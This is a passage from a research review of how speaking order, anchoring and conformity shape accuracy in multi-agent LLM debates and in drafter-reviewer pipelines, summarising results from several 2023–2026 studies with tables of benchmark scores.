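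The prompt may also make the effect larger. According to the study's description, after the first reply, every agent receives the earlier answers with a request to treat them as advice and give an "updated answer", even if it hasn't answered yet. An agent that had to answer alone before reading the others might be harder to sway.

The decision rule also matters. Under a majority vote, a strong model that speaks last still has only one vote of three, and the other models cannot respond to its last message. The opposite order might work better in a system that returned the last answer. The experiment also covers only multiple-choice questions and two strong models from a single family, and the weak models in each group are identical copies. Xu and colleagues note that writing, planning or coding might produce different results. The rest of their study, on personality prompts, always puts the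 strong model last.

### Some models follow and others don't

The advantage of speaking first depends heavily on the model that speaks next. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, such as "the author is at fault" or "no one is at fault", and each debate ended when they agreed or after four rounds. Because these questions have no correct answers, the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

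When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90 percent of the debates ended in the first round. In the reverse order, 40 percent did. When neither model could see the other's verdict, they agreed on 66.1 percent of the conflicts. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4.1 agreed far more often after reading Claude's verdict, while Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, but a gap of about 50 points across 1,000 conflicts is too large to be chance.

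They then estimated two tendencies for each model. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from the previous round, and within-round conformity is its tendency to choose a verdict another model has just given in the same round. The table shows how much each tendency multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict.

| Model | Own verdict in the previous round | Each earlier speaker in the same round |
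|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | × 8.31 | × 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | × 4.39 | × 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | × 2.76 | × 5.21 |

For example, suppose a model would choose a certain verdict 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4). If one earlier speaker in the round has chosen that verdict, the probability rises to about 70 percent for GPT-4.1 and 57 percent for Gemini, but stays at about 20 percent for Claude. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and estimated that another model's choice of a verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would choose it too.

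GPT-4.1 readily followed another model before giving its own verdict, but rarely changed its verdict afterwards. In simultaneous debates, where it gave its first verdict before seeing anyone else's, it later changed that verdict in only 3.1 percent of conflicts with Claude and 0.6 percent with Gemini. If Xu and colleagues' models behave similarly, much of the first speaker's advantage may arise in the opening round. The shaft and key example fits this, since the strong model dropped its correct answer in its first message.

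Debates among all three models suggest that second place can matter too. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, over 70 percent of the conflicts ended with GPT-4.1's favoured verdict, that the author was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. An experiment that moves one model only between first and last place would miss such an interaction.

### The discussion ordering effect of 2023

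In discussions of up to four turns that Li and colleagues ran between pairs of judges, speaking first gave an advantage even though both models had already written their reviews. When the two models initially disagreed, GPT-4 never changed its opinion if it spoke first. Claude changed its opinion twice when speaking first, both times in discussions with GPT-3.5. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 all changed their opinions more often when they spoke second.

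The strength of the model mattered too. Across both positions, GPT-4 held its opinion in 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76.

The effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. Li and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with human experts on 140 questions.

| Pair, stronger model first | Accuracy, stronger model leads | Accuracy, weaker model leads | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
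| GPT-4 and Claude | 74.3 | 72.9 | +2 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 75.0 | −5 |
| Claude and GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 70.0 | −4 |

In two of the three pairs, accuracy was higher when the weaker model led, the opposite of Xu and colleagues' average result. The differences were two to five questions, and the standard deviations of these scores range from 1.1 to 1.8 points, so the results are weak evidence for either order. They do show that a leader's tendency to keep its opinion does not necessarily make the discussion more accurate, even when the leader is the better judge.

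### Testing all six orders

Two studies ran three agents in every possible order. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles and asked them whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted reasonable paraphrases and inferences, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. A majority vote combined the agents' second-round verdicts, and special rules applied when there was no majority.

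Because Ji tested all six orders, the results give the panel's full order gap on each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Worst order, accuracy | Best order, accuracy | Order gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 500 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 1.6 |
| VitaminC | 250 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 2.0 |
| HaluEval | 250 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 2.4 |
| Composed | 200 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 3.5 |
| WiCE | 500 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 4.0 |
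| SciFact | 250 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 8.0 |

On five of the datasets, the gap may be mostly noise. In a separate test with 120 examples, repeated runs of the same panel varied by about 3.3 points. Accuracy should vary somewhat less on larger datasets, but the best and worst of six runs will usually be further apart than two runs picked at random. The gap of 8 points (20 of 250 examples) on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is harder to explain as noise.

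Ji also found that the first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured, which was "not supported" for the skeptic and "supported" for the advocate. Overall accuracy can hide this shift. Half of the examples in each dataset were supported, so a lean towards either verdict corrects some errors and causes others.

Order may work differently in Ji's experiment than in Xu and colleagues' debates. Ji's agents reasoned independently in the first round and read one another's arguments only in the second, so no agent could influence another's first answer. The effect may come from the order in which the second-round prompt listed the arguments. What the agents could read also affected accuracy. On WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, accuracy was 83.6 percent when they had the full history of the previous round and 78.8 percent when they did not. This 4.8-point difference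 is larger than the gap between the best and worst orders on that dataset.

The other study that tested all six orders, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found an early lean towards a partisan first speaker that had largely disappeared by the closing statements. Its agents gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rated each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition, such as stricter gun control. Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on the average ratings for abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). The study reports no such result for its fourth topic, illegal immigration.

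These agents had less freedom to converge than the ones in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Two of the agents here had instructions to support a party and win over the neutral agent, so speaking first was not enough to settle the matter for everyone. The group also had ten rounds to answer the opening statement, compared with four for Xu's agents.

The closing statement may have weakened the effect of order. In a separate comparison, the researchers either announced the final statement or ended with an ordinary round. The neutral agent moved 43 percent of the way back from its average mid-debate position to its opening one with the announcement, and 31 percent without it. The Republican agent moved further from its opening position with the announcement and barely moved without it. Attitudes in the closing statements therefore partly reflect the request for a final statement, and the experiment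 does not show whether the first speaker's influence would have faded as much without that request.

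## In a chain of drafts and reviews, which position counts most?

The last position usually counts most when the pipeline uses the last model's answer as its final output, mainly because a weak model there can make a correct answer wrong. In the debates described above, where a majority vote decided the answer, the first speaker gained influence. In pipelines with one drafter and one reviewer, the effect of swapping the two varies widely, because some reviewers solve the question again from scratch while others mostly keep the draft.

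### Three models in six orders

In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested every order of three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 8 billion parameters each, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion. Each model writes one answer in turn, and the last model's answer is the result.

The researchers compared partial observation, where a model sees the question and only the answer immediately before its own, with full observation, where it sees every earlier answer. In a chain of three, the setting changes only what the third model reads, because the second has just one earlier answer to see.

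The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems). When each model worked alone with a prompt to reason step by step, Smol scored 29 percent on MMLU and 45 percent on GSM8K, Llama scored 57 and 88 percent, and Qwen scored 66 and 89 percent. The next table gives each chain's accuracy in percent.

| Order | MMLU, partial | MMLU, full | GSM8K, partial | GSM8K, full |
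|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen, Smol | 48 | 44 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen, Llama, Smol | 56 | 49 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen, Smol, Llama | 74 | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Smol, Qwen, Llama | 76 | 76 | 91 | 90 |
| Llama, Smol, Qwen | 78 | 72 | 93 | 96 |
| Smol, Llama, Qwen | 75 | 69 | 95 | 93 |

Under partial observation, the order gap is 30 points on MMLU and 29 on GSM8K. Under full observation, it is 33 points on MMLU and 35 on GSM8K. When Ji tested all six orders of a debating panel, the largest gap was 8 points.

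### The last model accounts for most of the gap

Grouping the six orders by their last model shows where the gap comes from.

| Last model | MMLU, partial | MMLU, full | GSM8K, partial | GSM8K, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smol | 52 | 46.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama | 75 | 76.5 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen | 76.5 | 70.5 | 94 | 94.5 |

Each average covers two orders that differ only in which of the other two models goes first. Swapping those two under partial observation changes MMLU accuracy by 8 points when Smol is last, 2 when Llama is last and 3 when Qwen is last. On GSM8K, the changes are 5, 0 and 2 points. The largest change in either setting is 11 points, on GSM8K under full observation with Smol last.

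The choice of last model accounts for 93 to 98 percent of the variance among the six scores, depending on the test and the setting. Some of that is expected by chance, since three averages fitted to six random numbers would account for about 40 percent of their variance.

Nearly all of the effect comes from one model, Smol. Under partial observation, chains average 75.5 percent on MMLU with Smol first, 76 with Smol in the middle, and 52 with Smol last. Without the two orders that end in Smol, scores range only from 74 to 78 on MMLU and from 91 to 95 on GSM8K. The table is strong evidence against putting a very weak model last, but it gives little evidence about how to order models of similar ability.

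Smol scored 29 percent on MMLU when working alone. It did better in last place, so it made some use of the answers it received, but it also seems to have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. In the order Llama, Qwen, Smol under partial observation, Smol revised answers from Qwen, which scores 66 percent alone, and the chain scored 48 percent.

The stronger models seem to have depended much less on their input. When Qwen was last under partial observation, it received either Smol's answer or Llama's. The chain scored 78 percent on MMLU with Smol's answer and 75 percent with Llama's, although Llama is far more accurate alone. If Qwen had relied heavily on the previous answer, the chain should have scored higher with Llama's.

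Liang and colleagues also conclude that a chain should not end with the smallest model. The differences among the other orders are too small to support their inference that the best order depends on the task. Llama → Smol → Qwen leads on MMLU and Smol → Llama → Qwen leads on GSM8K, each by only 2 points.

### Sample size and training

The MMLU scores come from 100 randomly chosen questions, so each percentage point is one question. A score of 75 percent therefore has a 95 percent margin of error of about 8.5 points. Chance could explain the differences among the four orders that end in Qwen or Llama, but not the drop of more than 20 points when Smol is last. Liang and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars.

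The chains also used generation settings chosen by small trained networks. Liang and colleagues trained these networks with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and left the language models unchanged. For each answer, a network chooses six settings, including the temperature and the maximum length. Its training task was summarising news articles, not answering MMLU or GSM8K questions. One of its inputs is the model's place in the sequence, so moving a model can change the model's settings as well as the text it receives.

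The trained settings mattered more than the order of the stronger models. Under partial observation, the chain of Llama, Smol and Qwen scored 93 percent on GSM8K with them and 79 percent without them, which is lower than the 89 percent Qwen scored alone.

With the trained settings and partial observation, a chain of three copies of Qwen scored 78 percent on MMLU and 94 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the best mixed orders. The high scores of chains that end in Qwen therefore don't show that the other two models were necessary.

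### Claude and Codex swap roles

With two models, the order determines which one drafts and which one reviews. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested both arrangements with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they ran through OpenAI's Codex coding tool and call Codex. They reported that Claude's pass rate fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent when Codex could rewrite its work.

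The models wrote Python programs for 116 medium and hard tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. A program passed if it succeeded on hidden tests. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete final program, either the original or a new version. Each model also reviewed its own drafts.

| Drafter | Reviewer | Pass rate, percent | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
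|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4 | | |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Codex | none | 71.6 | | |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5 | 21 | 6 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the drop from 91.4 to 82.8 percent has a p-value of 0.046, and the rise from 71.6 to 89.7 percent has a p-value of 0.001. The evidence that the two mixed orders differ is weaker. Claude reviewing Codex passed 104 tasks and Codex reviewing Claude passed 96, a gap of 6.9 percentage points with a corrected p-value of 0.144. Xiang and colleagues therefore don't claim that either order is better, and they say the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the difference in ability.

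Swapping the roles changed the result on 15.5 percent of the tasks. Thirteen passed only with Claude as reviewer and five only with Codex. The gap in pass rates is smaller because these changes partly cancel out.

### Good drafts leave less to fix

When drafts are strong, a reviewer has few errors to fix and many passing drafts it could break. Of Claude's 116 drafts, 106 passed and 10 failed, so a reviewer must fix failing drafts at 10.6 times the rate at which it breaks passing ones to keep the number of passing drafts the same. For Codex's drafts, of which 83 passed and 33 failed, the ratio is only 2.5.

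A reviewer that is equally good at reviewing can help with one model's drafts and slightly hurt another's. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64 percent of the failing ones and broke 7 percent of the passing ones, which added 15 passes. At the same rates, it would have fixed between six and seven of Claude's failing drafts and broken between seven and eight of its passing ones, for a net loss of about one.

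The actual loss was ten tasks, because Codex fixed only 30 percent of Claude's failing drafts and broke 12 percent of the passing ones. The failures that remained may have been harder to find. The prompt may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, since the reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and return an "improved version" of any incorrect solution. The prompt had no separate step for deciding whether to change the draft.

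In one case that Xiang and colleagues examined by hand, Claude's passing program kept a sorted list to track a moving median. Codex replaced the list with a heap, and the new version failed. The researchers think Codex tends to discard a draft's structure when uncertain, while Claude tends to repair one part, but they did not count rewrites. Some of the fixes did not correct logic. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading Codex's solution.

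### When ability looks like an order effect

The final pass rates for the two orders differ by only 6.9 points. The order effect seems larger when measured by how much review changed the pass rate, since review added 18.1 points to Codex's drafts and removed 8.6 from Claude's, a gap of 26.7 points. The two gaps differ because Codex's drafts started at 71.6 percent and Claude's at 91.4 percent.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, avoid this problem by measuring review in two ways:

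gain over the drafter = final accuracy − drafter's standalone accuracy

gain over the stronger model = final accuracy − stronger model's standalone accuracy

When Claude reviews Codex's drafts, the result is 18.1 points higher than Codex alone but 1.7 points lower than Claude alone, which passes 91.4 percent. When Codex reviews Claude's drafts, the result is 8.6 points lower than Claude alone, and Claude is both the drafter and the stronger model. Measuring the gain over the drafter credits the review with capability transfer, the increase that comes from a stronger reviewer supplying answers it could have given alone.

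The two measures also show how much a comparison of the two orders can mislead. If we compare gains over the drafter, we get

difference in gain = order gap + difference in standalone accuracy.

For Claude and Codex, the apparent order effect is 26.7. Almost three quarters of that (19.8) is the difference between the two models' scores when each works alone, which leaves 6.9.

Comparing the pairing with the stronger model alone is fair, and it is also practical because of the difference in cost. Claude alone cost $0.226 per task, while Codex followed by Claude cost $0.443 and passed two fewer tasks. On these problems, a developer with access to both models would have gained nothing from the pairing.

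### Swapping roles in 48 pairs

Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of open-weight models in both orders, so each model in a pair served as both drafter and reviewer. The 12 models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and software graded every answer. The reviewer received the drafter's full response and was told to keep a correct answer and fix a wrong one. The reviewer's answer counted as the final answer.

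The most striking pair is Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics. Qwen's review raised Llama's accuracy by 33.2 points, but the final accuracy was still 6.4 points lower than Qwen's alone. In one example, the models had to count the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama's list of primes stopped at 29, so it answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when working alone, but as reviewer it copied Llama's incomplete list and also answered 10.

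Of the 96 drafter-reviewer directions, only nine were clearly more accurate than the stronger model alone. In eight of those nine, a weaker model reviewed a stronger one's draft, usually with an ability gap of no more than 7 points. A stronger reviewer improved on the drafter's accuracy in 42 of 48 directions but beat its own standalone score in only one. A weaker reviewer made the drafter's answers worse in 22 of 48 directions. In the worst programming example, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points.

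On average, the final answer was 3.1 points less accurate than the stronger model alone when the stronger model reviewed, and 1.6 points less accurate when the weaker one did, so putting the weaker model last was better by 1.5 points. Comparing final accuracy with the drafter's instead makes the stronger reviewer look about 9 points better, with a gain of 7.6 points against a loss of 1.6 for the weaker reviewer.

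The published averages can be converted into counts per 1,000 questions, which show what happens to each model's right answers.

| Type of question | Number | Final answer right, stronger model reviews | Final answer right, weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger model is right alone | 182 | 84 | 157 |
| Only the weaker model is right alone | 75 | 57 | 14 |

On the remaining 743 questions, the two models are either both right or both wrong when each answers alone. Review by the stronger model adds a net nine right answers on these questions, while review by the weaker one loses five.

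In both rows, a model's right answer is much more likely to end up as the final answer when the model drafts than when it reviews another model's wrong draft. The stronger model's 182 right answers lead to 157 right results when it drafts and 84 when it reviews. In these pipelines, the first position affected the final answer more than the last did, even though the last model wrote that answer.

Having the stronger model draft first therefore protects its right answers, but leaves most of the weaker model's right answers unused. Choosing the right answer whenever either model had one would have produced 257 right answers from these two groups. The stronger model alone produced 182, while review produced 171 with the weaker model last and 141 with the stronger model last.

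These results come from moderately sized models that answered without an extended reasoning mode. Zhang and Shrestha did not test the largest commercial models. When they reran two mathematics directions with Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on, the result was still about 3 points below the reviewer working alone.

### A draft with nothing in it

Comparing the result with the stronger model alone is still not enough to show that the draft helped. The reviewer also receives a different prompt, and this can change its accuracy even if the draft contains nothing useful. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separate the two with four conditions:

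- x₁: the drafter answers alone.
- x₂: the reviewer receives the question and the draft, and returns a revised answer.
- x₃: the reviewer answers alone.
- x₄: the reviewer receives the same instructions as in x₂, but with a placeholder in place of the draft.

The placeholder is formatted like an answer but has no relevant content. It is an empty function for programming tasks and two generic sentences followed by an arbitrary letter for multiple-choice questions.

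The gain over the drafter then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part, re-solving, is the difference in accuracy between the two models when each works alone. The second, scaffold, is the effect of asking the reviewer to revise something instead of answering directly. The third, content, is the effect of giving the reviewer the real draft instead of the placeholder.

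On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3 percent of questions correctly, and revision by Gemini 3 Flash raised this to 87.4 percent. Of the 54-point gain, re-solving contributed +56.6 points, scaffold +0.5 and content −3.0. Gemini alone scored 89.9 percent, so the apparent success of the review came from Gemini's own ability to answer the questions.

Ning and colleagues then reversed the roles. They tested two pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (451 expert-level multiple-choice questions) and LiveCodeBench (1,054 problems). Pair 1 is GPT-5-mini with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and pair 2 is Gemini 3 Flash with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Results are accuracy in percent.

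| Test and pair | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Stronger revises weaker | Stronger revises placeholder | Weaker revises stronger | Weaker revises placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 57.6 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 57.6 | 30.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 2 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
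| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 51.6 | 26.5 |

In all six comparisons, the result was more accurate when the stronger model came last. The advantage ranged from 3.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam with pair 1 to 29.8 points on GPQA with pair 2. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the large differences, because when each model answered the questions alone in two separate runs with the same prompt, its two scores never differed by more than 1.6 points. The 3.8-point difference is less certain because it is only 17 questions.

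Weaker reviewers benefited from strong drafts. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 26.8 points higher with Gemini's draft than with the placeholder. This gap may exaggerate the benefit, because the placeholder's arbitrary letter is usually wrong and might mislead the reviewer. But GPT-4o-mini's review still lowered accuracy from the 89.9 percent of Gemini's drafts to 57.6 percent.

Weak drafts lowered strong reviewers' scores on LiveCodeBench but made no statistically significant difference on the multiple-choice tests. In pair 1, GPT-5-mini solved 83.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems when revising Flash-Lite's programs and 87.0 percent when revising an empty function. Flash-Lite's drafts lowered the score by 0.6 points on easy problems and 5.1 points on hard ones. For pair 2, the overall scores were 78.1 percent with the weak model's drafts and 86.0 percent with an empty function.

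The LiveCodeBench results also show that a pipeline can outscore the stronger model alone even when the weaker model's work did not cause the improvement. GPT-5-mini scored 61.1 percent alone and 83.9 percent when it reviewed the weaker model's draft, but it gained even more when it was given the empty function instead. Ning and colleagues suggest that an unfinished program leads the model to produce a complete one with the required input and output.

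### How much does the reviewer rely on the draft?

How much reviewers rely on the draft helps explain why some experiments favour a strong reviewer and others don't. Suppose one model scores 90 percent alone and another scores 70. If reviewers ignore the draft, the pipeline scores 90 percent with the stronger model last and 70 with the weaker model last, a 20-point gap even though neither model has influenced the other. If reviewers always keep the draft, the pipeline scores 20 points higher with the weaker model last.

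The next table compares the actual results with these limits. A positive number in the last column means the pipeline did better with the stronger model as reviewer.

| Models and test | Difference in standalone accuracy, points | Advantage of stronger model last, points |
|---|---|---|
| 48 open-weight pairs, average | 10.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude and Codex, LiveCodeBench | 19.8 | +6.9 |
| Pair 1, GPQA | 14.6 | +7.1 |
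| Pair 2, GPQA | 56.6 | +29.8 |
| Pair 1, Humanity's Last Exam | 4.9 | +3.8 |
| Pair 2, Humanity's Last Exam | 30.4 | +15.5 |
| Pair 1, LiveCodeBench | 10.5 | +19.3 |
| Pair 2, LiveCodeBench | 14.6 | +26.5 |

In the first six rows, the order gap lies between the two limits, so the draft had some influence but did not always determine the final answer. In the last two rows, the gap exceeds the difference in ability because the review instructions themselves raised the stronger model's score far more than the weaker one's.

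The drafter's and reviewer's influence are closest to equal in the 48 pairs. One possible reason is that the reviewers in these pairs read full worked solutions, which contain many steps to copy. The multiple-choice drafts of Ning and colleagues contained only two short reasons and a letter. Zhang and Shrestha also told the reviewer to retain a correct solution, whereas Ning and colleagues asked it to find errors and give its own best answer. The instruction to retain a correct solution is probably not the main cause, because when Zhang and Shrestha removed it in four directions, the reviewers kept no more of their own right answers. The models also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

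An experimenter needs more than the final scores of the two orders to separate an order effect from capability transfer. Each model's standalone accuracy on the same questions shows how large the gap between those scores would be if the reviewer ignored the draft. Replacing the draft with a placeholder shows whether the draft's content changed the reviewer's answer. If the final score equals the reviewer's standalone score and stays the same with the placeholder, there is no sign that the draft made the system more accurate, and the order has only determined which model's ability the system uses.

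### When the drafter writes the final answer

A weak reviewer does less damage if it can't edit the draft itself. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested a pipeline in which the reviewer accepts or rejects a solution and writes a critique, but only the drafter makes changes. The drafter, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Each reviewer then received the same 100 solutions, and the drafter had one chance to revise those the reviewer rejected.

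| Reviewer | Final answers right | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite itself | 58 | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64 | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B solves almost none of these problems alone. As a reviewer, it accepted nearly everything and changed no final answers, but doubled the number of tokens used. If such a model had come last and been able to rewrite answers, it could have lost many of the 52 right ones, as Smol apparently did in the three-model chains.

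The drafter's control over the answer also limited the harm from its own bad reviews. Flash-Lite rejected 18 of its own correct solutions, but it left the answer unchanged in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in only three. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have finished with 43 right answers instead of 58, fewer than with no review.

The best reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from a different family that Tanveer describes as mid-tier. It raised the score from 52 to 64 (p = 0.0005). It found fewer errors than Flash-Lite but almost never rejected a correct solution. The six-point difference between these two reviewers' final scores could be chance (p = 0.238). The test slightly understates gpt-oss-20b's ability to find errors, because a usage limit cut off 16 percent of its reviews, which the system counted as acceptances.

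Tanveer presents the result as evidence that the reviewer's ability determines which answers it rejects. The study gives no standalone score for gpt-oss-20b, so the result doesn't show that combining the two models was better than using one. If gpt-oss-20b can solve more than 64 of the 100 problems, using it alone would have been more accurate than using it to review Flash-Lite.

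## Why would an early answer change the later ones?

An early answer can change later ones for at least four reasons. A model may anchor on the first answer and adjust it too little. It may favor an answer because of the name attached to it, or change its own answer because several models seem to agree. It may also weigh a text differently depending on its position in the prompt. The evidence is strongest for agreement and text position, but a single debate can involve all four.

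In the jacket example, model C would have answered £75 alone but wrote £80 after reading B's message. The four explanations predict different results if an experimenter alters C's prompt:

- Under anchoring, B's £80 should pull C even without a name on it and with no other model agreeing.
- If C deferred to B's name, the pull should weaken when the name is missing or sits on the other answer.
- If C conformed to a majority, a second £80 should strengthen the pull and a £75 should weaken it.
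- If text position was the cause, moving B's finished message to another place in the prompt should change its effect.

### Anchoring on the first answer

The idea of anchoring comes from psychology. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The researchers had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little.

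A similar process in a pipeline would begin when the first model's answer enters the second model's prompt. The second model would check or adjust that answer instead of solving the problem from scratch, and keep whatever it doesn't check. Its message would then give the third model the same starting point. The Qwen3-8B reviewer fits this description, since it listed the primes correctly when it worked alone but copied an incomplete list from Llama's draft.

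Copying a worked solution isn't proof of anchoring, though, because the solution is also evidence. If models anchor, an earlier answer should influence them even when it carries no information. Ning and colleagues came close to testing this with placeholder drafts that answered multiple-choice questions with an arbitrary letter. In eight comparisons, a model's accuracy when it revised the placeholder was within four percentage points of its accuracy when it answered alone. The letter therefore seems to have had little influence, although the instructions also changed, and a switch from one wrong letter to another wouldn't affect accuracy.

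*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested a related effect, in which earlier verdicts in a conversation change a model's later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this code production-ready?", about 63 pieces of code, forum comments and meals. They did this first with no history and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or an even mixture. Each model judged each item ten times in every condition.

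When the model was given a history, its most common verdict differed from the original one in 15.3 percent of the comparisons. The effect was larger when the model was unsure. Temkit's measure of the shift averaged 4.1 percentage points on items where all ten original verdicts agreed and 13.5 points on the items with the most mixed verdicts. This resembles anchoring in people, whose estimates also move most when they are uncertain.

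The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes a pull towards whichever verdict dominated the history, with "no" pulling harder than "yes". But the paper's formula takes the share of "no" verdicts after a mostly-"no" history and subtracts the share without a history. The published result is −0.113, so "no" became about 11 percentage points less common. In a separate measurement on the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B also became more likely to answer "yes" after a mostly-"no" history. The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but it doesn't establish that later verdicts move towards the earlier ones.

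Five one-sided verdicts also had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-item conversation, at the end or spread through it, so the first answer had no special role. These verdicts were about other items, whereas in a debate the earlier answers are about the question the model is about to answer.

Li and colleagues ran discussions between pairs of judges, which are closer to a debate, and with only two models there was no majority to follow. The leader changed its opinion less often. Anchoring would explain this, but so would text position, because the leader's review also came first in the prompt.

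### Deference to a model's name

A model may learn from its training data that people regard some models as more reliable than others. If a prompt then attributes an answer to a model with a good reputation, the name can act as evidence that the answer is right. This effect should be greatest when the model has little other evidence. If this is right, swapping the names on two reviews while keeping the reviews in the same order should change which answer the model favours.

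Shehata and Li gave their simulated reviewers no arguments, but their results don't separate the effect of a name from the effect of its place in the list.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied the identity of a wrong majority instead. When the prompt gave the majority no identity and the model had to answer immediately, it conformed in 13.3 percent of cases. This fell to 7.6 percent when the majority belonged to a different group from the model (p = 0.004). A majority supported the wrong answer in both conditions, so the difference comes from who appeared to support it.

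Asking the model to reason before answering removed most of this difference. Conformity was then 6.7 percent with no identity and 5.6 percent with the outside group, a gap that chance could explain. Reasoning may give a model its own evidence, so it relies less on the group's identity. But identity also had much less room to lower a rate that started at only 6.7 percent. However, in Shehata and Li's experiment, the order of the names changed GPT-5.4's accuracy even though the model wrote out its reasoning.

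A model can favor a name itself, not only the reputation for accuracy attached to it. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models choose the strongest candidate from machine-written résumés. Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred certain names, even after the researchers controlled for what the names suggested about a candidate's background. GPT-4o-mini chose among the names almost evenly. The study tested people's names, not the names of AI models.

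Deference to a model's name can't explain every order effect. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' debates were copies of a single model with no assigned personas, so none had a better name than another. Even so, answers further down the list had more influence.

### Conformity to an apparent majority

Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s are the model for most research on conformity. People were asked to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group at least once, but far fewer did so when one actor gave the right answer instead.

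Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' agreement as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along to be accepted or avoid disapproval and may privately disagree. According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), earlier experiments on language models measured how often answers changed, but few varied social pressures, such as whether an answer is public, separately from the information in the other answers. Following a majority can be sensible when the other models are likely to be right, which matters when deciding which model should answer first.

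In a round-robin debate, conformity could turn one early answer into a majority. If the second model adopts the first model's answer, the third reads two messages that agree. If the third adopts it too, the first model reads unanimous agreement in the next round. The three messages look like separate opinions, although only the first was independent.

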